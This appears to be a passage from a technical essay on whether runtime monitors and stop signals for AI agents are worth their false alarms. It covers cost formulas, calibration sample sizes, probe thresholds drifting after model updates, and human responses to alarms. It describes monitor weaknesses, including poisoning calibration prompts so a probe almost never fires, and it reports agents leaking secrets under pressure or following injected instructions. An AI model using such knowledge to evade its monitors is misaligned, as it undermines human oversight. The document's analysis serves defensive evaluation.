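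Stopping an agent two steps before it would have corrected itself gains almost nothing. If half of a monitor's hits are like this, the average B is about half what it seems and the break-even ratio doubles. Waiting for the agent to correct itself has drawbacks too, since the slowest correction took 78 steps and many errors were never corrected. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor to identify the lasting errors as soon as they occurred. It found 59% to 75% of them, depending on the agent, but they did not test whether intervening based on its predictions improved results.

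Self-correction by agents also makes monitors look more effective than they are. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that watches coding agents and sends them corrective advice without pausing them. After one piece of advice, 91% of the agents stopped misbehaving and made progress. Some would have done so anyway, and the paper notes that advice sometimes arrived after the agent had already recovered.

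A 15-day trial that ran the system on half of Meta's live traffic provides better evidence. Engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session, and the agents processed 5.3% less text. These gains are small, but a mistaken warning does little harm if it doesn't interrupt the work. The trial did not measure whether the finished code was better.

Warnings can still do harm if the agent gives them too much weight. Wang and colleagues tested a different system, in which a stronger model advises a coding agent about its mistakes. The advice raised a weaker agent's success rate by 4.2 points and lowered a stronger agent's by 3.2.

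### Predicting whether a response will help

All these monitors predict failure or detect errors, but an owner needs to know whether intervening would change the result. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured this by returning agents to the same point in an ALFWorld task and trying continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The risk score could not separate the two groups. Making its probabilities more accurate would not have helped, because the cases would have stayed in the same order.

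Training the monitor on the results of handovers, with everything else unchanged, closed about four-fifths of the gap between its choices and the best possible ones. Zhang and colleagues then ran 300 new tasks in which a stronger model, GPT-5.4, could take over. A controller that acted on predicted failure handed over 48% of the tasks and had a success rate of 37%. One trained on the results of handovers handed over 35% and had a success rate of 45%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%.

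These results support Vasudev and colleagues' claim that predicting failure well is not enough, but they count against the view that a better monitor has little to offer. The gains were large when the monitor had the right target and a capable agent could take over. On HotPotQA, where the only response was for the same model to check its own answer, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

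### Stops that come too late

The robot monitor in the previous section needed a false-stop rate of about 1% and had one of 7.25%. Timing explains much of the monitor's poor result. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recorded 1,562 simulated robot episodes and saved the complete state of the robot and its controlling model every 8 or 10 steps. They then ran 128,340 branches from many of these saved states. In some branches the robot simply continued, while in others it first carried out a fixed recovery manoeuvre of pausing, releasing any object it held and moving back.

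The first of the two robot models failed 66 times. Only 14 of those failures had a saved point from which continuing was more likely than not to succeed, and the last such point typically came at step 44 of 220. With the recovery manoeuvre, that number rose to 33, and the last such point typically came at step 64. The monitor stopped failing attempts at step 133 on average, when stopping could save little except time. Its alarms came too late partly because the chance to recover disappears so early. An alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

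Their formula for the highest affordable false-stop rate includes this delay. In the notation used here it is

highest affordable F = (p/(1 − p)) × H × (B/K)

which is the break-even rule solved for F. B and K are in units of one reset, the cost of putting the robot and its objects back at the start. The paper sets the time of a typical successful attempt, 97 steps, at a tenth of a reset.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
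|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | Failures for each success | 0.137/0.863 = 0.159 |
| H | Share of failing attempts that the monitor stops | 0.879 |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.1/97 = 0.00103 |
| B | Time saved by a correct stop | c × (220 − 133) = 0.090 |
| C | Cost of completing the task from a new start | 0.297 |
| K | One reset, less the time left in the interrupted attempt, plus C | 1 − c × (116 − 62) + 0.297 = 1.241 |

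B excludes the reset because a failed attempt needs one whether or not the monitor stops it. The break-even false-stop rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090/1.241, or 1.01%. At the actual rate of 7.25%, 1,000 attempts include about 121 correct stops, which save the equivalent of 11 resets, and 63 false stops, which waste the equivalent of 78. About 800 attempts still succeed, so the net loss is 0.084 resets per completed task, a 28% increase in what each task requires.

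Even a detector that stopped every failing attempt at the very first step would lose money if its false-stop rate exceeded 2.8% to 3.3% with this robot model, or 2.0% to 2.4% with the other, depending on when the false stops occurred. A developer who chose the common 5% target for false stops would therefore lose money with any detector.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even on the weakened robots, where stopping helped, it saved at most 0.043 resets per completed task. Replacing the reset with a gentler response, the recovery manoeuvre, made more difference. It made the monitors' losses 3 to 13 times smaller, because a false alarm no longer threw away a good attempt. Even so, no monitor was clearly better than doing nothing with the two unweakened models.

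The monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons based on AUROC and the timing of alarms, which are the usual tests of a detector, but none of the 15 that compared their cost with that of never intervening. Every failure in the study was an attempt that ran out of time, so counting steps was enough to give a perfect AUROC over whole episodes.

### Failures that do lasting harm

Failures in these experiments wasted time or left a task undone, but caused no permanent loss. The robots were simulated, and the penalty for a reset was assumed. Zhang and colleagues used agents with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. The critic on HotPotQA was smaller still, although a version more than 20 times larger predicted no better. The numbers may not apply to an agent that can delete a company's records.

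A monitor that would otherwise not be worth having can become worth having if failures cause lasting harm. Suppose each failed attempt by the first robot model also broke something, and stopping at the alarm always prevented the breakage. By the same formula, the monitor would be worth having at its actual false-stop rate of 7.25% if the breakage were more than about 0.6 times as bad as a reset.

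This holds only if the alarm comes before the damage. If the object broke at step 100, an alarm at step 133 would save only the same few seconds as before, however expensive the object was. When the harm is irreversible, H should count only the alarms that come in time to prevent it.

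## Measuring the error rates that matter

A difference of a few percentage points in F can determine whether a stop is worth having, as it did for the robot monitor in the previous section. To measure H and F for a real system, its owner has to define the harm, choose the unit in which stops cause losses, and collect separate cases for setting the threshold and for testing it. The owner then has to fix the threshold, and only then count hits and false stops.

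### Defining the harm

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) set up a workplace in which one AI agent holds a secret, such as a token for releasing software, that its operator has ordered it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the first agent often refuses several times and then gives in. Before each of the first agent's outputs, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) estimates whether the output will contain the secret.

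Raghav counted a leak whenever the exact secret appeared in an output. This definition requires no judgement to apply, but it doesn't quite match the operator's rule. In two of the episodes counted as leaks, the agent had only written the secret back into its own protected file, which the rule allowed.

Raghav found a bigger mismatch in new episodes where the operator permitted sharing. Just after the agent had read the secret, the probe fired on 98% of forbidden disclosures and on at least 97% of permitted ones. So it detects disclosures, whether or not they break a rule. An owner who tested it only on traffic without permitted disclosures would measure a low F, but in use the probe would stop nearly every legitimate disclosure that followed a read.

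### Choosing the unit

If each alarm sends one output to a reviewer, the cost of a false stop arises per output. If an alarm ends the whole task, the cost arises per task, and one false alarm anywhere in the task is enough. With a false-stop rate of f per check and n independent checks, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false stop is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For f = 5%, Gao gives these values:

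| Checks per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks stopped | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

To stop only 5% of harmless tasks with 20 independent checks each, the owner would need a false-stop rate of about 0.26% per check.

Real checks are rarely independent. The share of tasks stopped can be as low as f, if the same tasks set off every alarm, or as high as nf (capped at 100%), if no task sets off more than one. More data on single checks won't show where a system lies in this range, so the owner has to count the tasks that are stopped.

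Raghav did so for the 51 test episodes in which the agent came under pressure but never leaked. The median episode had 23 checks. If alarms were independent and occurred at 5% of checks, about 69% of the episodes would have had at least one, but 59% did. With so few episodes, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 71%, so this count alone doesn't rule out independence. The differences between scenarios are better evidence of clustering, since the probe flagged 1.9% of the harmless outputs in one scenario and 14.3% in another.

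Clustering helped only a little. The next table shows what the choice of unit does to the likelihood ratio in the same test.

| Threshold | Unit | H | F | H/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One output | 31/38 = 82% | 77/1,407 = 5.5% | 15 |
| Original | Whole episode | 33/38 = 87% | 30/51 = 59% | 1.5 |
| Stricter | Whole episode | 10/38 = 26% | 2/51 = 4% | 6.7 |

The original threshold might suit a system that sends single outputs for review. It is close to useless as a rule for shutting the agent down, because it would end more than half of the harmless episodes. The stricter threshold avoids most of those mistaken shutdowns but misses nearly three-quarters of the leaks.

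These figures also need intervals. Raghav's 95% interval for the 82% hit rate runs from 67% to 91%. Two false stops in 51 episodes are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 13%, so the last ratio in the table is very uncertain.

### Keeping calibration and test cases apart

Raghav chose the stricter threshold using the test episodes themselves, to show the trade-off, so its 4% is probably too optimistic. Setting a threshold on the episodes that trained the probe is worse. A threshold set that way to stop about 5% of harmless episodes stopped 29% of new ones. A detector adapts to its training cases and gives the harmless ones unusually low scores. The owner therefore needs separate sets of cases for training, choosing the threshold, and measuring H and F, and shouldn't adjust the threshold after seeing the last set.

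The sets must also be unrelated. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in one published benchmark also appeared in its training set. Near-copies cause the same problem, so cases that share a template, a user or a conversation should go into the same set.

### How many harmless cases a limit needs

Suppose an owner wants to be 95% confident that F is at most 5%. The most cautious approach is to set the threshold at the highest score among m harmless calibration cases, so that none of them fires. This fails only if all m cases happened to come from the lower 95% of harmless scores, because more than 5% of future harmless cases would then score above the threshold. For independent cases, the chance of that is 0.95ᵐ. It has to be 0.05 or less, so

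m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The owner therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. The minimum is 29 for a 10% limit, 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. An approximation is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Under this rule, if an event doesn't occur in n cases, the 95% interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n.

With more cases, the threshold can be a little lower. Gao's version of the calculation allows one of 100 harmless calibration cases to fire under a 5% limit, and four under a 10% limit. Allowing five to fire under the 5% limit would put the true rate above 5% about 62% of the time.

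Repeated measurements of one case don't count as extra cases. Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibrating a monitor of a web-browsing agent. No threshold could meet even the 10% limit on false stops with 95% confidence, so the monitor never fired. Its false-stop rate of zero and AUROC of 0.87 don't show that it was useful.

The same arithmetic applies to the hit rate, H. An owner who tests the signal on 59 independent dangerous cases without a miss can be 95% confident that H is at least 95%. With 14 cases and no misses, the owner can be 95% confident that H is at least 80%.

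### A high AUROC with no hits

Gao used AgentDojo to test the monitor that caught none of 38 dangerous cases despite an AUROC of 0.92. In this benchmark, the data returned by an agent's tools contain malicious instructions. The agent attempted each case ten times, and the monitors tried to predict which attempts would carry out the instructions. Results were counted by case, so a false alarm on any safe attempt made the whole case a false stop.

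A 5% limit allows only thresholds above nearly all harmless scores. In this test, the two highest-scoring harmless calibration cases scored at least as high as every unsafe attempt in the 38 dangerous cases. The AUROC also measured performance on single attempts, while the threshold had to allow for the highest score among several. Gao had set a minimum of 40 dangerous cases in advance and therefore labelled the evidence insufficient. That caution is fair for the exact rate, but with no hits in 38 cases, the upper end of the 95% interval for H is still only about 9%.

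Three other monitors had thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but each fired on 14 or 15 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7% to 20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, a monitor would have raised 14 or more false alarms in only about one in 570 tests, so the test cases evidently differed from the calibration cases.

Gao also found monitors that worked better. One that recognised high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.96 and caught 64% of them under the 5% limit.

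### Thresholds for output in progress

Schirmer and colleagues' monitor checks a language model's output at every step, but they measure the false alarm rate per output. If the finished output is safe, an alarm at any step counts as a false alarm. The measured rate therefore already includes the added chance of a false alarm from repeated checks, and they don't need to assume anything about whether the steps are independent.

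Their simpler rule uses n safe calibration outputs. If k of these set off an alarm at some threshold, that threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

For a 5% limit, this requires at least 19 safe outputs and allows four alarms in 100. It needs fewer cases than the 59 above because its guarantee is weaker. The false-alarm rate stays within the limit on average over all the calibration sets the owner might have drawn, but it can still exceed the limit if the owner draws an unlucky set. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small, chosen share of calibration sets, but it requires a threshold that raises fewer alarms and usually more data. The stricter version makes sense when an owner will depend on one threshold for a long time.

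The same method can limit misses instead if it is calibrated on unsafe outputs. The owner then has to accept whatever false-alarm rate results. In the tests on mathematics problems, a low limit on misses led to many false alarms.

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and future cases could have come from the same source in any order. Gao's 20% false-alarm rate shows what can happen when this assumption fails. *KAISEN* (2026) found a similar problem with a monitor meant to detect changes in the mix of patients assessed by a clinical risk model. At one setting, the monitor detected 40 of 48 artificial changes and raised 27 false alarms. The misses and false alarms came from different groups of patients, so the remedy was to calibrate the monitor separately for the patients it would serve, rather than adjust its threshold.

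### When an update moves the threshold

The resemblance can also disappear suddenly when developers replace the language model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts from a language model's internal activity. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then switched to a related or newer language model without changing the probe or threshold. In 11 of 18 tests, the false-stop rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

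| Update | F before | F after | H before | H after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1% | 15% | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 1% | under 0.1% | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The first update raised the scores of both harmless and harmful prompts, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The likelihood ratio of a firing fell from about 39 to 5. The second update lowered the scores, and the probe began to miss most harmful prompts. An owner who watched only for complaints about false stops would have thought the probe had improved.

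AUROC hardly changed in either case, so checking it after an update isn't enough. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) uses AUROC to decide whether a monitor has become outdated, and by its criteria none of the 18 probes had.

A better check is to keep the harmless calibration prompts, score them again with the updated model, and set a new threshold. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim report the result, this brought the false-stop rate back to within a few per cent of its target without any new labels. Recalibrating this way doesn't confirm the hit rate, which requires labelled harmful prompts. The stored prompts also need protection. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold rose so far that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

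### Estimating the hit rate when dangers are rare

Dangerous actions are often harder to find than harmless ones. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, an owner who labels randomly chosen actions will need to label about 59,000 to find 59 dangerous ones. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) points out that at a rate of one in a million, finding the first takes a million labels on average.

Reviewing the alarms takes little work, but it finds only the dangers the filter caught. The filter in the first section checked 100,000 actions, fired on 1,079 and caught 80 of 100 dangers. Suppose reviewers examine every alarm and find those 80, then examine a random 1,000 of the 98,921 actions that raised no alarm and find no dangers. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the actions that raised no alarm could still be dangerous. That would be 297 misses, so the hit rate could be as low as 21%.

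The reviewers would do better to sample most heavily where misses are most likely. If the filter's scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, 14 of its 20 misses are among the roughly 4,000 highest-scoring actions it did not flag. Reviewers can label a large share of these and a small share of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A miss that had a 1-in-2 chance of selection counts as two, and one that had a 1-in-100 chance counts as 100.

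Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divided the cases into groups, allotted labels to each group in proportion to its size, and applied this weighting within each group. They estimated a classifier's overall error rate rather than its hit rate, but the problem is the same. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave about as precise an estimate as 900 random ones. The gains were often much smaller. On a set of breast cancer data, the scores predicted the errors poorly, so weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while weighting within groups was about 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling.

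Poor scores are a particular concern for a stop signal because the worst misses may be dangers that the detector scores as ordinary, and a sample guided by those scores will seldom include them. It is safer to guide the sample with a second detector as well, and to check some cases purely at random. The reviewers must also be able to recognise the dangers in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which offers guidance on judging the safety of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

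### Synthetic dangers

The usual alternative is to create dangers and count how many the monitor catches. The tester then knows which cases are dangerous and can make as many as the calculation requires.

Synthetic cases are most convincing when a monitor fails on them. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) used artificial financial audit documents for 100 companies, each in a clean version and a version with errors. The 100 versions with errors were statistically indistinguishable from the clean ones. Real documents could not have shown this, because nobody would have known which ones contained errors.

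Success is harder to interpret, since the tester may have built the cases to contain exactly what the detector looks for. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its test of a program that searches company computers for unauthorised AI agents. The synthetic agents in the test reproduce the traces that the program searches for, and nearly all of them show those traces continuously. Real agents come and go, so a scan at a random moment could miss them.

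Even a test made up of realistic cases may include them in the wrong proportions. *DataTrace* (2026) tested how well three AI models could find the causes of faults in data-processing systems. The best model was right 43% of the time on artificial faults and 70% on ten real incidents, and the weakest was right 11% and 10% of the time. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but three models would do so by chance one time in six. The two sets shared no fault types. Results like these might help an owner choose between detectors, but they can't supply the H for the break-even formula, which requires a hit rate for each kind of danger and an estimate of how common each kind is in practice.

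### Dangers the monitor never sees

Dangerous cases that never reach the monitor count as misses too. The share of dangerous cases that do reach it is the monitor's coverage, and

H = coverage × hit rate on the cases it sees

In Raghav's development episodes with the model Qwen3-32B, 44% of leaks were in the agent's ordinary replies rather than in its tool use, so a filter that checks only tool use covers 56% of leaks. If it caught 82% of the leaks in tool use, its true hit rate would be 46%, and no change of threshold could raise it above 56%. A test set of recorded tool calls would give the 82% figure because it would leave out the leaks in ordinary replies.

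Omissions are also easy to overlook, because a monitor that examines actions has nothing to examine when an agent fails to act. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) ran an agent 30 times without planting any errors, and 11 runs failed. In seven of these, the agent stopped before finishing, which monitors of its step-by-step records could not detect. A five-line program that checked whether the task was complete caught all seven, with no false alarms in the 30 runs.

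## How people respond to a signal that is often wrong

H and F determine the outcome when a stop is binding. If the signal is only an advisory alarm, the outcome also depends on how people respond to it, and their response changes as they learn how often it is wrong.

The human factors researcher Joachim Meyer divided people's response to an alarm into compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance means getting on with other work while it is silent, assuming all is well. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, explain that false alarms should reduce compliance, because people who have answered several alarms for nothing will answer the next one late or not at all. This is called the cry-wolf effect. Misses, they add, should reduce reliance, because people who know the alarm can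 miss a danger keep checking for themselves, and their other work suffers.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two effects are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half the trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right 60% of the time.

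| Alarm | H | F | Seconds to report a failure | d′ of the students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| Many misses | 20% | 0% | 0.88 | 2.61 |
| Many false alarms | 100% | 80% | 1.91 | 2.04 |

Misses did not affect compliance. Students responded to the alarm that missed most failures in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as to the perfect alarm. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. The alarm with many false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But they handled the joystick worse while it was silent than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may be so noticeable that people stop trusting the whole system.

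These students tried to separate true alarms from false ones. They reported a failure after 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, which raised the likelihood ratio of the alarms they acted on from 1.25 to about 3.3. They could have done far better without the alarm, since a d′ of 3.03 gives a ratio of about 14 at a neutral threshold. By Good's theorem, free information can't hurt an ideal user, but real users were slower and less accurate with this alarm than with none.

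### Probability matching

People tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, a habit called probability matching. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled data from earlier experiments and found that people followed more alarms without checking when a larger share of alarms were true. They also trusted silence more often when it was more often correct.

Matching is a poor policy for someone who can't check. Suppose 70% of alarms are true and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. A person who answers every alarm is right 70% of the time, while a person who answers a random 70% of them is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Under the rule derived earlier, acting is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds K/(K + B), so without further evidence a person should answer either all of the alarms or none.

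Many people eventually follow either nearly all alarms without checking or almost none, although averages can hide this. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 students kept a simulated drone steady while looking for people in photographs, with an alarm that was right 70% of the times it sounded. By the last quarter of the experiment, 31 of them were following either more than 90% of the alarms unchecked or fewer than 10%, and the two groups were almost equal in size. The average share followed unchecked rose from 29% in the first quarter to 54% in the last, which on its own would look as if students were gradually matching that share to the 70% of alarms that were right. The students who rarely followed an alarm unchecked weren't necessarily ignoring it, since some may have looked at the photographs first.

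The cry-wolf effect depends partly on whether people have the means and the time to check an alarm. Schuler describes experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek in a simulated chemical plant, where alarm precision ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check the alarms, they left many of the low-precision ones unanswered. When they could look at the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took some effort. A heavier workload on their second task made them ignore alarms again.

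### The 70% figure

Human factors researchers often say that an aid less than 70% reliable is worse than none. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who collected 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid. The comparisons came from 20 studies according to Schuler, or 16 according to a later re-analysis. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison from −2 to 2, depending on whether the aid made performance significantly worse or better. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the percentage of cases the aid got right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 77%.

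The re-analysis appears in *Separation Management*, a report by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. The crossover moved only to 65%, but the interval widened to 39–72%.

The evidence is weaker than even that interval suggests. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group, and one was the gauge experiment described above. Without those two studies, the data contain no crossover. In all nine comparisons where an aid did harm, people were doing several tasks at once, and their performance fell on a task other than their main one. By contrast, an aid that was right 67% of the time greatly improved performance when a visual search was people's only task.

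The mix of errors matters too. In the gauge experiment, the two imperfect alarms were both 60% reliable, but students were significantly worse at detecting failures with the one that gave false alarms.

A bigger problem with using the figure elsewhere is that the share of alarms that are true depends on how often dangers occur. Six of the studies report enough to work out this frequency, and in those between about 5% and 50% of cases were dangerous. Suppose a "70% reliable" alarm gets 70% of dangerous cases and 70% of harmless cases right. If half of all cases are dangerous, 70% of its alarms are true. That share falls to 11% if 5% of cases are dangerous, and to about 1 in 430 if 1 in 1,000 is dangerous.

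The FAA ran into this problem when it tried to apply the standard. Its Conflict Probe software warns air traffic controllers, up to 20 minutes ahead, that two aircraft may come too close together. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether it was accurate enough to help. When they counted the times it correctly gave no warning about aircraft that passed fairly near each other, it scored above 72%. When they left out all the times it correctly gave no warning, it scored below 39%. The software's score could therefore fall above or below the entire interval, depending on how these cases were counted. They also looked for a cutoff based on precision or hit rate, but neither reliably predicted whether an aid would help.

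Finally, both reviews included only studies in which people could see all the information the aid used. Such people can do the job themselves, so a bad aid can make their performance much worse. People have no such information about a coming earthquake, so even a mediocre warning may help them. To find out whether an aid helps, its owner has to compare people working with and without it, at a realistic workload and with dangers about as rare as they are in practice.

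### When more false alarms helped

Wickens and Colcombe found that an alert with more false alarms can be the better one. Student pilots used a joystick for a task resembling flight control while watching a display of nearby aircraft. An alert warned them if another aircraft would come within three miles. Twelve pilots used a version with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and another twelve used one with a lower threshold and four false alarms for every miss. Both versions were right 75% of the time. The first four rows of the table describe the simple on-off form of the alert.

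| | Equal errors | Four false alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts the alert caught | 36 of 46 | 42 of 46 |
| False alarms | 10 of 34 | 16 of 34 |
| Precision | 78% | 72% |
| d′ of the alert | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| d′ of the pilots | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Error in the joystick task | 273.7 | 244.7 |

The pilots who got more false alarms were much better at recognising conflicts and about 11% more accurate with the joystick. The joystick result fits Meyer's account, because an alert that rarely misses a conflict lets pilots look away from the traffic display and attend to flying.

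The evidence on compliance is mixed. With the lower threshold, pilots took about a second longer to respond when the joystick task was easy, which fits the cry-wolf effect. But a separate analysis of their responses to correct on-off alerts suggested higher compliance. The large gain in accuracy is also hard to explain, because the alert was only slightly better. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave each conflict time to become clearer, but they acknowledge that much of the gain remains unexplained. Some of it may reflect differences between two small groups, since different pilots used the two versions.

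False alarms were also less frequent in this experiment than in the gauge experiment, with the alarm sounding in 47% of harmless trials rather than 80%. More than half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course. If only 1 case in 1,000 were dangerous, with the same H and F, fewer than 1 alert in 500 would be true. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to such settings, where the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger.

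### Good aids that people underuse

People also discount aids that deserve more trust. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people with an aid that had a d′ of 3, which at a neutral threshold means catching 93% of signals and giving false alarms on 7% of trials without one. The aid also displayed a level of certainty for each judgement. If a person has a d′ of 2 and makes errors independently of the aid's, combining their judgements ideally would give a d′ of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. The participants fell far short of this ideal. They did about as well as the least efficient methods of combining judgements would predict, and they made worse use of the aid than pairs of people make of each other's judgements.

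Schuler describes experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified vessels with the help of an aid. They used the aid too little at first and adjusted only slowly with experience. They also reduced their use more when its reliability fell than they increased it when its reliability improved. If this pattern is general, an owner who installs a poor alarm and improves it later may benefit less from the improvement than they would expect from the new H and F.

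### Raising the threshold to keep people's trust

Imperfect compliance doesn't necessarily change the break-even point. Let s be the share of alarms that people act on. If they can't tell true alarms from false ones, s reduces the benefits and the costs equally:

gain = s × [pHB − (1 − p)FK] − running costs

If people act on a constant share s of alarms, the gain from the signal is smaller, but the best threshold doesn't change. If they act on a smaller share when more alarms are false, raising the threshold can increase s enough to make up for the extra misses.

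Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked this out for weather warnings using the earlier cost-loss model, in which protection costs C and an unprotected loss is L. In their example from Aesop's fable, sending six villagers to the hillside for an hour at $10 each costs $60, and losing three sheep at $200 each costs $600, so C/L is 0.1. If everyone always responded, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

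In their simplest case, the forecast probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the forecasts are accurate, so that danger follows 30% of the forecasts of 30%. The forecaster warns when the probability exceeds a threshold t. The average saving per occasion, as a share of L, is then

s × [(1 − t²)/2 − (C/L)(1 − t)]

The first term in the brackets is the chance that a danger occurs and a warning precedes it. The second is the cost of responding to every warning. Roulston and Smith then assume that s equals t, so people act on 30% of warnings if the threshold is 30%. The next table applies this to the villagers.

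| Threshold | Warnings that are false | Warnings people act on | Saving if everyone complied | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 10% | 40.5% | 4.1% |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | 38.5% | 11.6% |
| 59% | 21% | 59% | 28.5% | 16.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 80% | 16.0% | 12.8% |

Raising the warning threshold from 10% to 59% gives up almost a third of the possible saving but makes people six times as likely to respond. Above 59%, the loss from not warning outweighs the gain in compliance. When protection costs almost nothing, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. That would be far too high under the ordinary cost-loss model, since the cost of protecting against severe weather is often low relative to the potential loss.

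The result depends heavily on how people respond. With a milder response to false alarms and C/L at 0.01, Roulston and Smith find a best threshold of about 30%, which cuts expected costs by more than half compared with a threshold of 1%. For rare events and very intolerant users, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because such users act only on near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur. Roulston and Smith assumed these responses for illustration and say that how the threshold really affects compliance is poorly understood. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté‐Cornell, 1986) presents an earlier model that also accounts for people's memory of past alerts. It includes how far ahead to warn as well, since an earlier warning leaves more time to act but is more likely to be false.

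### Weather warnings in the laboratory and the field

In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) tested raising the threshold. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was above 20%. Most participants saw a temperature forecast with advice on whether to salt, and LeClerc varied how likely frost had to be before the advice was to salt. A control group saw only the forecast. After exclusions, 354 participants remained. The table covers the participants who saw no probabilities, and its costs are expected costs per night.

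| Advice to salt at | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms among them | Cost of always following the advice | Participants' cost | Trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | $963 | $1,084 | 2.29 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | $920 | $1,050 | 2.42 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | $963 | $1,033 | 2.69 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | $1,138 | $1,042 | 2.57 |
| No advice | | | | $1,084 | 2.37 |

The group with the most false alarms did no better than the group without advice. Across all the groups with advice, including those who also saw probabilities, trust rose as false alarms became rarer. Compliance was highest at the two middle thresholds. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, in line with Roulston and Smith's argument, made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance. Keeping the 20% threshold and also telling people the chance of frost worked better, cutting their cost to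 $991.

This is only a weak test of Roulston and Smith's model, because the share of false alarms fell by just four percentage points between those two thresholds. It also cannot show how people treat an alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that LeClerc and his co-author Susan Joslyn called the cry-wolf effect moderate and said false alarms might be a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

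Evidence from real disasters is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor of Carnation, Washington, drove to the evacuation site each time the warning siren sounded and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But LeClerc cites a study of hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would do so again. He also cites research suggesting that some people stay because official orders don't seem to fit their circumstances, which has little to do with false alarms.

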